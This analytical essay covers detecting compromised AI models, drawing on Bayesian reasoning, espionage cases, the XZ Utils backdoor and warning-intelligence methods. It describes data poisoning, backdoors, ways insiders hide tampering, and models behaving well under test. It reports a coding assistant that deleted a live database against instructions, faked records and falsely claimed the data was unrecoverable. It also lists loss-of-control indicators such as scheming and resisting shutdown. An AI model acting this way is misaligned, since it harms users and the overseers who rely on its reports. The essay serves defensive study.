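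That last step assumes that a search would turn up hard evidence against 99% of real killers. This assumption would not hold for poisonings with potassium chloride, which, as the same article notes, a post-mortem cannot identify after a day or two. Data poisoning is more like a potassium chloride poisoning than a stabbing, because it leaves so little evidence in the finished model.

Police first investigated the English doctor Harold Shipman in 1998 but did not find enough evidence to charge him. They later learned of altered wills, and on investigating further found that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their medical records. He may have killed as many as 250 people.

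The absence of an event can be good evidence when everyone would have noticed the event. In Fisk's account of the 1969 exercise, an analyst who expected the Soviet Union to call up its reservists before attacking could treat the lack of a call-up as evidence against an attack. For a model developer, the equivalent might be a check that runs on every training job, so that the lack of an alarm means the check ran and passed.

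### Where a prior could come from

The prior of 1 in 1,000 is illustrative, like the other figures in the worked case, and the answer is very sensitive to it.

| Prior | Probability of compromise if the signs are independent | With the possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

She may not need to settle on a single prior. Suppose the company would start a full investigation at a probability of 10%. If the signs are independent, they raise any prior above about 1 in 440 past that threshold. If she allows for the possible repair, the prior must be above about 1 in 90. It is easier to argue about whether the prior is above such a threshold than to name an exact number.

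The most obvious source for a prior is a count of past cases. For nurses, Gill and colleagues cite a rate of very roughly 1 serial killer per 2 million nurses per year. Even this rate is shaky, because the lists of known killers are short, with perhaps 20 to 30 Western cases in five decades, and omit killers who were never caught. For a while the lists also included de Berk and an Italian nurse, Daniela Poggiali, but courts later acquitted both.

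AI developers have no such list. The public cases, such as the edit to Grok's prompt and the text planted for DeepSeek's R1, are too few and too different to estimate a rate from. If 1% of models were compromised, a perfect search of 300 models would find at least one about 95% of the time, so finding none suggests that the rate is below 1%. But if the search catches only 20% of compromised models, finding none suggests only that the rate is below 5%. A clean history therefore only weakly supports a low prior, unless the industry's tests are good.

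Another approach is to break the prior into steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone tries to alter a given model, a 10% chance that whoever tries gets the necessary access, and a 10% chance that the attempt then works. Multiplying these gives a prior of 1 in 1,000. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the prior could lie anywhere between 1 in 37 and 1 in 27,000. That range is very wide, but people who know the company can argue about each step separately. For example, a developer with strict controls on its data can justify a lower figure for access than one without them.

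A company could also use a rate from a related field, such as the rate of insider sabotage at software firms. It would then have to justify the comparison and leave out incidents caused by carelessness.

The prior, whatever its source, must not already reflect the signs that will be counted later. If the investigator chose a prior of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000 because someone had approached the engineers, she cannot also multiply the odds by 2 for those approaches.

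### Do rough numbers help?

Some statisticians think calculations like these imply more knowledge than anyone has. The Dutch econometrician Aart de Vos's analysis of the evidence against de Berk illustrates their concern. He started from a prior of 1 in 100,000 and used four likelihood ratios: ½ because she had never confessed, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 7,000 for the number of incidents, and 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a compulsion. He multiplied the prior by these ratios as if they were independent and got odds of 8.75 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 90%, which he argued was too low to convict her.

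Meester and colleagues reply that such facts can hardly be expressed as numbers, and that a different prior would give a very different answer. They are right about the prior, since de Vos's ratios would give about 47% with a prior of 1 in a million. When the judges asked for better numbers than Elffers's, Meester and colleagues refused because, they said, no best number existed. A precise figure can also do harm just by circulating. According to Gill and colleagues, "1 in 342 million" persuaded even experienced journalists who had not found the other evidence convincing.

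Supporters of rough numbers answer that people who avoid numbers make the same judgements without showing them. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick saw a "disciplinary potential" in probability mathematics. He later argued that analysts who write "very likely" disagree just as much as those who write figures, only less visibly. He also cited research suggesting that people judge single items of evidence better than they combine them.

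The 1969 exercise gives this some support. At the start, the six analysts' estimates of the probability of a Soviet attack ranged from 20% to 85%, and Fisk calls their reasons for differing "murky at best". Their disagreements became specific once they had to estimate how likely each event was if an attack was coming and if it wasn't. One analyst treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war. Fisk valued the method as an "accounting system" for such judgements.

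There is less evidence that it improves forecasts. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probabilities were always lower than their intuitive estimates, and no attack came. But any method that produced low probabilities would have looked accurate that month, and Fisk did not claim that the calculation gave better forecasts. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes later CIA projects, calls its method "very modest" and gives equal credit to a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing the group's.

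De Vos's analysis was rough, but readers could see what it depended on. The toxicological evidence was later discredited, and replacing his ratio of 50 with 1 lowers the probability of guilt from 90% to 15%. Nobody could have made that correction to a verdict that only called her innocence extremely improbable. In the worked case, a manager who told the board that the probability of compromise was 4.6% would be giving too precise a figure. It would be more honest to say that it is probably a few per cent or less, that it could be ten times higher if such attacks are more common than supposed, and that somebody should find out tonight whether an engineer repaired that file.

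## Past cases of compromise found, missed or blamed on the wrong person

In the worked case, an old copy of one file could do more to settle the question than any number of further odd signs. Investigators of real compromises have often kept collecting odd signs instead of looking for comparable evidence. The German navy never established that the Allies had broken its cipher. Aldrich Ames spied inside the CIA for almost nine years before the FBI arrested him. The FBI also spent years pursuing an innocent man while the spy it wanted was one of its own agents. In 2024, by contrast, a software engineer traced slow logins to the code of a backdoor.

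### Enigma

German forces in the Second World War enciphered radio messages with Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter through rotating wheels and a board of plugged wires. Polish mathematicians had broken it before the war, and the Germans soon had evidence of this. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency, the Germans captured deciphered German messages after invading Poland in 1939, along with papers showing that two mathematics students had received exceptionally large salaries. But the Polish officers the Germans questioned were too senior to know how the method worked.

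German cryptographers found a weakness in the way operators told each other the starting position of the wheels. They thought that exploiting it would take a special machine or a very long job on punched-card equipment, and doubted that the Poles had gone to such trouble. In 1940 they changed the procedure, added more plugged wires and stopped worrying. An Allied prisoner in North Africa later said that the British and Americans shared a large "park" of punched-card machines, but nobody followed this up. Meyer suspects that "park" was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, the headquarters of British codebreaking.

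By 1943 the navy had more specific reasons for suspicion. In April its commander, Karl Dönitz, learned that the Allies suspected U-boats in an area where none had used the radio for several days, so the Allies could not have found them by taking bearings on their signals. Weapons and Warfare, a history website, quotes him calling this "disquieting", but his new head of communications still maintained that Enigma was unbreakable. In early August, according to Meyer, Allied forces turned up at all the navy's meeting points at sea for about a week. That month an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The navy did not settle whether the Allies were reading its messages, and preferred to blame radar and treason.

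The Allies had worked to make radar look responsible. Before attacking a U-boat they had found by codebreaking, they usually sent an aircraft to "discover" it. The U-boat crew's report of an aircraft was then about as likely under radar as under codebreaking, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1, and a hundred such reports would have been hardly more useful than one. Attacks without this cover were much more informative. In March 1944 the Allies sank a submarine and a supply tanker without such cover at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean, and Meyer says this caused a crisis over the cipher.

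Radar was a good cover story partly because Allied radar was effective. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreakers, describes U-boat messages full of attempts to explain the enemy's mysterious superiority. In August 1943 the German navy set up a new section to study Allied location devices. Because the codebreakers were reading the messages, they had an unusually good view of what the Germans suspected.

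Treason was harder to rule out than radar, because a spy who saw an order could cause the same ambush as a codebreaker who read it. If ordinary patrols would find one meeting point in five, the chance of their finding five in a row would be about 1 in 3,000. That makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a spy or a broken cipher. Two trusted officers might have found out by inventing a meeting point, sending it only by Enigma, and waiting to see whether anyone came. An arrival would have pointed to a broken cipher. If nobody came, that would have been weaker evidence that the cipher was secure, because careful codebreakers might have ignored the bait.

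*Search for Security*, a study of the surviving naval inquiries, concludes that the investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. They also had little excuse for thinking codebreaking impossible, since their own navy was reading some Allied convoy messages. Meyer gives them slightly more credit. The navy eventually accepted that the Allies had almost certainly read its U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943, but thought this required captured or betrayed keys. Its precautions against betrayal also made the Allied codebreakers' work much harder. The Germans never settled the matter during the war, and their senior cryptographers still believed Enigma was secure after it.

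### Aldrich Ames

In June 1985 Aldrich Ames, who ran the counterintelligence branch for the CIA's Soviet operations, gave the KGB the names of more than ten important CIA and FBI sources. The Soviet authorities began to arrest them within months. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) describes how the CIA tried to explain its losses. It considered four main alternatives to a second traitor:

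| Explanation | What supported it | What counted against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee, had betrayed the sources | A KGB defector's information identified him in 1985, and he fled | He could not have known about some of them |
| The KGB was intercepting CIA communications | It would explain many losses at once | The CIA ran tests, and the KGB did not visibly react |
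| Each operation had failed through its own mistakes | A reviewer found problems in every case | There were too many failures in a short time |
| A Marine guard had let the KGB into the US embassy in Moscow | A fellow guard said that he had admitted it | The fellow guard retracted this |

Howard had betrayed CIA operations, which made the second traitor harder to detect. By mid-1988 the CIA had counted 16 lost sources. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, which left six that he could not have betrayed. An AI developer could face the same problem after finding one poisoned dataset. It would still need to check whether that dataset explains everything strange about the model.

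The KGB encouraged the wrong explanations. It spread word among its own staff that Howard was to blame, and gave false accounts of the arrests to officers Ames had identified as working for the CIA. It also made one arrested source contact someone in the United States so that he would seem safe. In June 1988 a KGB officer told the CIA that sloppy work had caused five of the losses, and analysts spent much of the next two years on his story.

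CIA staff suspected as early as 1986 that some of these stories were part of a pattern of deception. According to the committee, though, this suspicion brought them no closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting someone. That seems to have been their worst mistake in reasoning. If Howard and bad luck had explained everything, the KGB would have had much less reason to invent evidence. The deception was therefore evidence of another source, although that source could have been an intercepted cable as easily as a person.

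Another argument against a traitor was that the KGB would not have risked exposing its own agent by arresting so many people at once. Ames later said that his handlers agreed the arrests were unwise and apologised to him, but that the political leadership had left them little choice. Similarly, an obvious trace does not rule out deliberate tampering with a model, because a clever attacker might be careless or take orders from somebody who is.

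The first tip about Ames himself came in November 1989, when a colleague reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means and that his wife's family was not rich. An investigator found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000 with no sign of a mortgage. The inquiry stalled when the investigator, who had no substitute, went on a two-month course and then worked on other leads. Ames passed a lie-detector test in April 1991, on his second attempt. In July, a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Ames's wife's family was prominent and financially stable, and the CIA put the inquiry on hold.

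Unexplained wealth was an ambiguous sign. A year before the tip about Ames, the CIA had investigated another officer from the same division who had trouble with lie-detector tests and was spending far more than his salary. He proved the money came from his spouse's inheritance. Ames told almost the same story, so investigators needed to look for a record that would be different if his story was false.

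Bank records helped point to Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer. In 1991 the CIA and FBI formed a joint team, which found that 198 CIA employees had had access to the lost cases. If each was equally likely to be guilty, the probability for any one of them was about 0.5%. The team picked out 29 for closer attention and in 1992 obtained Ames's financial records. It compared his deposits with the dates of his meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat he was supposedly assessing as a possible source. Many matched. FBI field-office files also listed meetings with Chuvakhin that Ames had never reported.

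Family money would explain Ames's large bank balance, but not deposits that followed his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. If an innocent man deposited cash on one day in ten, regardless of whom he had met, the chance that he would do so on the day after each of four particular lunches would be 1 in 10,000. If the dates of the deposits and lunches had not matched, comparing them could have cleared Ames, or at least weakened the case against him.

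The team had still taken a risk. Of the 29 suspects, it compiled a detailed chronology only for Ames and examined only his finances, so it could easily have built an impressive file on an innocent man. In this case the later evidence was direct. The FBI took over in 1993 and searched Ames's rubbish, where it found a note about a secret meeting. It also searched his home computer, which held documents about his dealings with the KGB. Agents arrested him in February 1994.

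### Robert Hanssen and Brian Kelley

The FBI went on looking for another mole, who was reportedly even more damaging than Ames. The mole was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mostly in Soviet counterintelligence and had been selling secrets to Moscow on and off since 1979. But the FBI believed the mole worked for the CIA, and its main suspect was a CIA officer named Brian Kelley.

Much of the suspicion of Kelley came from the case of Felix Bloch, an American diplomat whom the FBI suspected of spying. Hanssen had warned the Russians about the investigation, but Kelley was also among the few people who knew of it. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley says that only about seven people at the CIA knew, "and they eliminated everybody but me". The Washington Times (2011) also reports an FBI theory that only Kelley could have given the warning.

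Elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete. Suppose investigators had thought the leak equally likely to have come from one of the seven or from somebody else, and had no reason to single out any of the seven. Each of them would start with a probability of 1 in 14. Clearing six would raise the probability for the seventh to only 1 in 8, leaving 7 in 8 for people not on the list. The FBI left its own staff off the list, so it became nearly certain of Kelley's guilt when it had grounds for only a modest suspicion.

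Investigators searched Kelley's house and found a hand-drawn map of a park where Russian agents had been active. They thought the marks on it showed where he left documents, but Kelley says they were his jogging routes. He lived close to the park, which seemed to strengthen the case, but Hanssen lived even closer. The FBI had also compiled a description of the mole and asked one of Kelley's colleagues whether Kelley talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs. The description fitted Hanssen, who had received diamonds from the KGB.

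The FBI then tested Kelley, and the results suggested he was innocent. He passed a lie-detector test. When an agent posing as a Russian came to his door and offered to help him escape, he reported the visit the next morning. Kelley's lawyer, John Moustakas, says the investigators took both results as proof of how good a spy he was. Moustakas was not a neutral source. CBS News found that about a third of the team had thought Kelley was telling the truth.

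The mistake is tempting because passing the lie-detector test did make it more likely that Kelley, if he was a spy, was a master at beating it. The investigators apparently noticed this but overlooked that the pass also made him less likely to be a spy at all. Suppose that 90% of innocent people pass, that one spy in five is a master who always passes, and that the other spies pass 40% of the time. Spies as a group then pass 52% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.52 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.58, and would reduce a 50% suspicion to about 37%. It would also raise the probability that Kelley was a master, *if* he was a spy, from 20% to about 38%.

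Developers could make the same mistake by treating a passed audit as a sign that the model has a well-hidden loyalty.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that focusing on Kelley was justified. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) calls the initial choice of suspect understandable, but finds that the team became too committed to it and lost some of its objectivity. Several senior managers had serious doubts, but the FBI wrote its report to prosecutors as if there were none. The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search.

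In 1987, an FBI task force looked into the betrayal of two valuable sources and found that document controls were too poor to list who at the FBI had known about them. The task force investigated nobody, then reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. That finding was very weak evidence because there were so few records to search.

Some signs pointed to Hanssen. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported unexplained cash in 1990, and Hanssen later broke into colleagues' computers and claimed he was demonstrating a security flaw. Szady questioned whether facts like these would lead anyone to conclude that a man was a spy. His doubt was reasonable, because people have cash for many reasons and a technically minded agent might well test the computers.

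The FBI's case-management system held much better evidence. Hanssen repeatedly searched it for his own name and address, and for the places where he and the Russians left packages for each other. An innocent employee might search for his own name, but he would have no reason to search for those places. The system could show who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation of wrongdoing. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have shown that Hanssen was worth investigating.

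Hanssen also used the same system to watch the people who were looking for him. In the spring of 1999 he found documents about the search that FBI staff had put on the system by mistake, and within a day he knew the name of the CIA suspect. He then decided to warn the Russians about the investigation.

The FBI offered a great deal of money for information that it hoped would convict Kelley, and in 2000 it obtained a Russian intelligence file containing a recording of the spy's voice. The voice was not Kelley's. According to CBS News, some of the team said that he must have used an intermediary, until somebody recognised the voice as Hanssen's. Agents arrested Hanssen in February 2001 after he left a package for the Russians. By then Kelley had been suspended from his job for a year and a half. The FBI was right that there was a mole, but that was never much evidence that the mole was Kelley.

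### XZ Utils

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring the performance of a Linux computer in early 2024 when he noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processing time. A login attempt took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He also remembered that a tool for finding memory errors had given odd warnings a few weeks earlier, after he had updated some software.

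The login delay occurred every time, on a machine that Freund controlled, so he could measure which code was using the time. The code was in XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing data. Slow logins usually come from a bug or a bad setting, but a compression library has little reason to do so much work during a failed login, which made this delay much more suspicious.

Freund first thought that someone had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, the version of Linux he used. He then found the same tampering in the original project's releases. The attacker had hidden the malicious code in supposed test files, and the instruction that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository. Comparing the two gave Freund direct evidence. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most of the stable Linux systems that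 companies use.

The backdoor let anyone with a secret key run commands on an affected machine through its remote-login service. Like the signature-based backdoor described earlier, it would not have responded to a tester without the key. Freund noticed a side effect, then found the backdoor by reading the code. An investigator of an AI model can also look for side effects, but she cannot trace them to a malicious line of code because the model's weights are not readable code.

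The releases came from an account called Jia Tan, which had begun contributing useful work in 2021. In 2022 several other accounts complained to the project's volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, that progress was too slow and urged him to share control. He had already said he had limited capacity for the work, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. After Freund's discovery the complaints looked like part of the plan, especially because some of the accounts had little other history.

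They would not have looked like that in 2022. Impatient users often complain to unpaid maintainers, and maintainers who are short of time usually welcome help. If 30% of comparable projects receive such complaints when nobody is attacking them, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Since very few projects are attacked this way, the probability of an attack would still have been tiny. A company that now treated every impatient user as an attacker would drive away many volunteers and learn little.

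Freund wrote that either the person behind the account was directly involved or their computer had been badly compromised. He thought the second less likely, because the account had been used to discuss "fixes" for errors that the backdoor caused. Like the KGB's stories about Howard, those fixes gave anyone who noticed the errors an ordinary explanation. The discovery proved that XZ was compromised and made it very probable that the account's owner was guilty, but it did not reveal who controlled the account.

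### How far the comparison goes

All these attackers influenced the evidence, and most of them knew something about how investigators would interpret it. An insider at an AI company could do the same by making an edit during a busy migration, or by adding a plausible note about a repair. In the worked case, believing such a note would lower the investigator's probability of compromise to about 0.2%. She should therefore check the note against something the suspect could not have written, such as a backup held by another team.

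She should also keep the inquiry's files away from any person or AI agent that might be a suspect. OpenAI says it used its own models to help identify the recording device in its conference room, which made sense because the suspect was a person. A developer that suspects a model should not let that model, or another trained on the same suspect data, sort the evidence.

Proof that a model is compromised would not identify the culprit. If 20 employees could have edited the data and nothing distinguishes them, the probability that any given one did it is 5%, or less if an outsider could have done it. The company can replace or retrain the model without accusing any of them. Suspicion of an individual is also weak evidence that a model is compromised until somebody finds a change to the model that this person could have made.

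These cases cannot be used to set a prior on whether such a suspicion is right, or to conclude that patient investigators usually find the culprit. Each became well known because somebody eventually exposed a real compromise. Compromises that nobody has found are missing, as are most investigations of innocent people. The CIA officer with the inheritance appears in the record only because the Senate was studying Ames.

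A model is in some ways easier to investigate than a person. The FBI could send someone posing as a Russian agent to the door of Brian Kelley, the CIA officer it wrongly suspected of spying, only once. A developer can run a similar test on thousands of copies of a model, changing whom the tester claims to represent each time, and no copy needs to know about the others. The developer can also retrain the model without the suspect data and compare the two versions. Neither test harms an innocent employee, but a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

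In other ways, a model is harder to investigate. The CIA knew something was wrong because its sources kept disappearing, but a backdoor may do no visible damage until somebody uses it. Investigators also have no bank deposits to check, as they did with Ames. Logs of who changed which data could provide similar evidence, but only if the company was already keeping them when the change was made.

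## Building a warning system for model compromise

Deciding which logs to keep is part of warning intelligence, which begins before anyone suspects an attack. Analysts imagine how an attack would unfold, list the steps the attacker would have to take, and work out what an observer could see of each. They then assign people to watch for specific signs, compare the reports with what is normal, and take their judgement to someone who can act on it.

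American intelligence agencies developed the method after the Second World War because Pearl Harbor had made them fear that another war would begin without a declaration. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* dates from 1959, when the agencies were still building their system. Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) condenses a classified textbook that she wrote in the early 1970s, after about 25 years of warning work.

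### From a scenario to a watch list

Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviet Union *must* take before it is ready for war. An indication is evidence that it is taking or has taken that action. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that reservists have received their papers is an indication. Grabo's looser definition of an indicator also included steps an enemy *may* take, such as cancelling leave, alongside those it must take, such as supplying its troops with ammunition. This makes lists longer and their entries weaker.

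To choose indicators, Patton asked which steps would follow only from a decision to attack, what evidence of those steps his colleagues would accept, and how preparations for an attack would differ from precautions. Grabo drew the answers from logic, the enemy's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. An AI developer can use logic and some published experiments, but has very few past attacks to study.

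Patton sorted indicators into four phases, from long-range preparations to the last hours before an attack. By the time Grabo wrote, most lists no longer used phases because the phases misled people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, while the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days. Preparation times for attacks on models could vary just as much. Someone could plant text on the web years before a training run, or swap a file an hour before a release.

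A list of warning signs is useful only if someone is watching for them. Patton wanted a national directory that made a named office responsible for every kind of warning information, however minor. He also planned separate lists for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for instance, might notice closed underground stations and missing fire engines, which could confirm a suspicion of civil defence preparations. Grabo found that people in the field seldom consulted the general list and needed to know exactly what to look for and where. At an AI company, two sentences about changed bank details would probably help the person who pays outside contractors more than a ten-page threat model would.

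The watchers also need to know how often warning signs appear in normal operation. Suppose a developer's engineers make late edits to approved datasets three times in an average month. If the edits are independent, five or more will occur by chance in about 18% of months, and nine or more in about 0.4%, so nine would justify some phone calls but five would not. Real edits bunch together before deadlines, so the developer should base its thresholds on its own records.

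Someone then has to put the reports together. In 1962 one group of American analysts studied the Soviet Union and Berlin while another studied Latin America, and for most of the year neither connected the Soviet Union's odd behaviour with Cuba. An AI company has a similar division if its security team sees the access logs and its researchers see the model's odd answers. Grabo's remedy was a single chronology of anomalies, ordered by when each event happened instead of when it was reported. If a supplier admits in June to a break-in that happened in March, the entry belongs in March, with that month's other anomalies.

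The last step is to tell someone. Patton described a committee of senior officers that normally met once a week but had on occasion sent a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being summoned. He wanted graded warnings. The first might convey only unease, the next would list further events that would make an attack likely, and the last would be that an attack was coming. Grabo added that a warning does not exist until the person who must act knows he has received one, so a worrying phrase on page six of a report doesn't count.

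### Capability, intent and noise

Military intelligence officers traditionally report what an enemy can do and leave out what he intends. Grabo agreed that a field commander should prepare for whatever the enemy can do, but thought that governments also need to judge intent. She considered capability some of the best evidence of intent, since states do not usually assemble huge forces at great expense without expecting to use them.

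Capability is much weaker evidence of intent inside an AI company, where employees can have it without any special effort. If 20 employees can edit the post-training data because it is their job, their access isn't evidence of their intentions. Access that someone has gone out of their way to get is better evidence, a little like troops massing on a border. An example is an engineer who works on the company's website and asks for permission to change the reward used in training.

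Patton admitted that his method had trouble with local crises, in which an army may already have everything it needs to attack except the order. An insider with write access also needs no preparation, so a warning system may have nothing to detect until he alters something.

Even when the signs exist, people have to pick them out. In her 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter called the relevant pieces of information "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading ones "noise". She argued that American officials had plenty of signals, which became easy to recognise only after the attack. But some signals were never available. Grabo, drawing on the deception researcher Barton Whaley, notes that the Japanese navy's war plan of 5 November 1941 gave accurate details of the attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia but left out Pearl Harbor, because commanders passed on that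 part of the order by word of mouth.

An AI developer has to deal with both noise and missing evidence. Access alarms, breaches at suppliers and harmless quirks in its models all produce noise, and collecting more data adds to it. But if the company never logged who changed a dataset, better sorting of the data it does have will not supply the missing record.

### Warning of cyberattacks and loss of control

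Computer security specialists have tried to borrow the method. *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (Lilly, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) proposed it to NATO's members and agencies, which were unhappy that their defences mostly reacted to attacks that had already happened. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance had published its own framework the year before. The framework's aim, as quoted in MeriTalk's *INSA Releases Framework for Better Cyber Threat Sharing*, is to break an expected attack into indicators that an organisation can monitor continuously.

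In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, applied the method to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, wanted to give warning of a hypothetical state in which people can no longer prevent or reverse what an AI system does. They chose seven indicators:

- Scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to share the developer's.
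- Manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators.
- Deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs.
- Self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition, such as obtaining permissions or outside help beyond set limits.
- Goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing an aim that looked right in training and is wrong elsewhere.
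- Model and behaviour drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

Their warning levels depend on where and how often such behaviour appears.

| Level | Main criteria |
| --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
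| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed and harm is occurring at scale |

The framework is based on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two crisis exercises. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

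An example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows how hard it would be to choose a level. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. They classify the incident as deception, self-preservation and scheming. It belongs at level 2 as an isolated incident in real use, but it also qualifies for level 3 because two or more indicators appeared in one system. Its three indicators, together with concealment and measurable harm, would also put it at level 4 unless that level requires incidents to be widespread, which is unclear because the criteria are joined by "and/or".

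The levels also rely largely on incident counts that aren't adjusted for usage. If one session in ten million produces something that looks like deception, a billion sessions will produce 100 cases and ten billion will produce 1,000, even though no model has become worse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also don't measure how often harmless faults produce their indicators. They treat insecure code as a case of goal misgeneralisation, and cite research that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of some 7,700 AI-generated files. That 12% is more like a baseline, and only a clear departure from it would be a sign of sabotage.

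When colleagues suggested a machine that would weigh all the reports and give a "temperature" reading, Patton replied that many of the reports were uncertain and the weights even more so. A colour-coded level has the same weakness, but it does show busy officials that something has changed, which was one of the Institute's purposes.

The larger difficulty in using the framework to detect compromise is that it is designed for a different threat, models that escape their operators' control. A compromised model may behave impeccably until its attacker uses it, so an untriggered backdoor would not raise the level. The framework also has no indicators for human actions, such as approaching an employee or making an unapproved edit. Its most useful entry is the mention of unlogged changes to a model in its description of drift. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take these changes as a sign that a system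 is modifying itself, but a person could equally have made them.

### Indicators of a compromised model

A list of indicators of compromise has to help an investigator tell tampering from theft, faults and the side effects of training. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner tested whether war indicators could distinguish between hypotheses. They chose 28 of the 123 indicators on the official American list and asked five experienced people to rate, from −2 to +2, how strongly each one supported or contradicted seven hypotheses, including surprise attack, limited war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent.

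The judges agreed closely on many indicators but hardly at all on others, partly because they understood the hypotheses differently. Ramsey and Boerner averaged the ratings for eight of the indicators. Surprise attack had a distinctive pattern of ratings, but limited war and guerrilla war had almost the same pattern, so an analyst could not have used those eight indicators to tell which of the two was coming. The experiment left out how likely each action was to occur and how likely anyone was to detect it. Ramsey and Boerner also suggested grouping indicators by how easily the other side could manipulate them.

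The table below is a new, untested adaptation of the method to model compromise. Its entries for how often each sign appears without a compromise are rough judgements, which a company should replace with counts from its own records.

| Stage | What would be seen | Who would see it | How common it is in innocent conditions | Follow-up that would discriminate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | An outsider asks who reviews training data or how its filters work | The employee, who tells the security team | Uncommon, though researchers and salespeople ask too | Establish who the client is and whether the answers would help with poisoning or only with theft |
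| Preparation | The same odd passage appears on many new web pages or in many code repositories | The team that collects pre-training data | Very common, because of spam and copying | Train small models with and without the passage and compare them |
| Access | Someone obtains permission to edit data or rewards that his job does not involve | Whoever grants permissions | Occasional, when people change teams | Ask the manager named in the request, by a separate channel |
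| Access | A contractor who writes training examples changes login and payment details together | The supplier's payments staff | Occasional | Call the contractor on an old number and read the examples sent since |
| Alteration | A dataset's checksum at the start of training differs from that of the approved version | An automatic check | Occasional, because of late repairs | Compare the two versions line by line |
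| Alteration | A reward changes without a second person's approval | The training team | Depends on the company's discipline | Score the same pairs of answers with the old and new rewards |
| Alteration | The deployed weights differ from the audited ones | An automatic check | Rare, mostly botched updates | Trace who replaced the file and audit the version in use |
| Concealment | Records of data edits are missing for some period | The security team | Occasional, because of storage faults | See whether unrelated logs stop at the same time, and consult a copy held elsewhere |
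| Concealment | Someone asks to skip or narrow an audit | The auditors | Common before a launch | Run the full audit and see whether the reason given was true |
| Use | The model favours one party under a narrow condition | Users or auditors | Rare, although quirks in general are very common | Swap the names, then test earlier saved copies |
| Use | Several accounts send the same strange phrase and get unusual answers | The team that monitors misuse | Common, because jailbreaks spread online | Try the phrase on models trained without the suspect data |

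The two automatic checks are probably the best entries, because a computer can make the comparison every time. They would still miss poisoned data that was already in the dataset when someone approved it.

Patton treated one indication as a reason to look for others that should accompany it. If a reward has changed without approval, the investigator should check whether logs are missing and whether anyone tried to narrow the audit. A single innocent event could produce several of these signs, like the undocumented repair in the worked case. For example, a rushed move to a new storage system could change permissions, lose logs and leave a dataset that doesn't match its approved version.

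### How warning systems fail

In October 1969, American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving unusually early towards the Plain of Jars in Laos and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks and then stopped. According to Grabo, they still believed the forecast, but their readers had begun to question an attack that had not come. The analysts renewed the warning in January, and the offensive began in mid-February.

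Grabo concluded that analysts should say whether an attack is likely but be very wary of saying when. That advice suits backdoors, which may go unused for years. An analyst who warns that a model will soon misbehave could seem wrong for a long time before it does. If she warns instead that someone has probably altered the model, her colleagues can start checking it immediately.

After many false alarms, people somewhat reasonably stop listening. If only one alarm in 50 has been real, a manager has good reason not to spend a day on the next one. Making each alarm quick to check will probably achieve more than urging him to stay alert. If each check is a five-minute comparison of two versions of a file, 50 alarms take about four hours.

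A list of warning signs can omit the method the attacker uses. In 1961 Western intelligence had better sources in East Berlin than almost anywhere else in the communist world. The available indications suggested that East Germany would stop its refugees by closing the border around Berlin, but on 13 August it instead closed the border through the middle of the city. Similarly, INSA (2018) found that many organisations concentrate on known threats and techniques in computer security.

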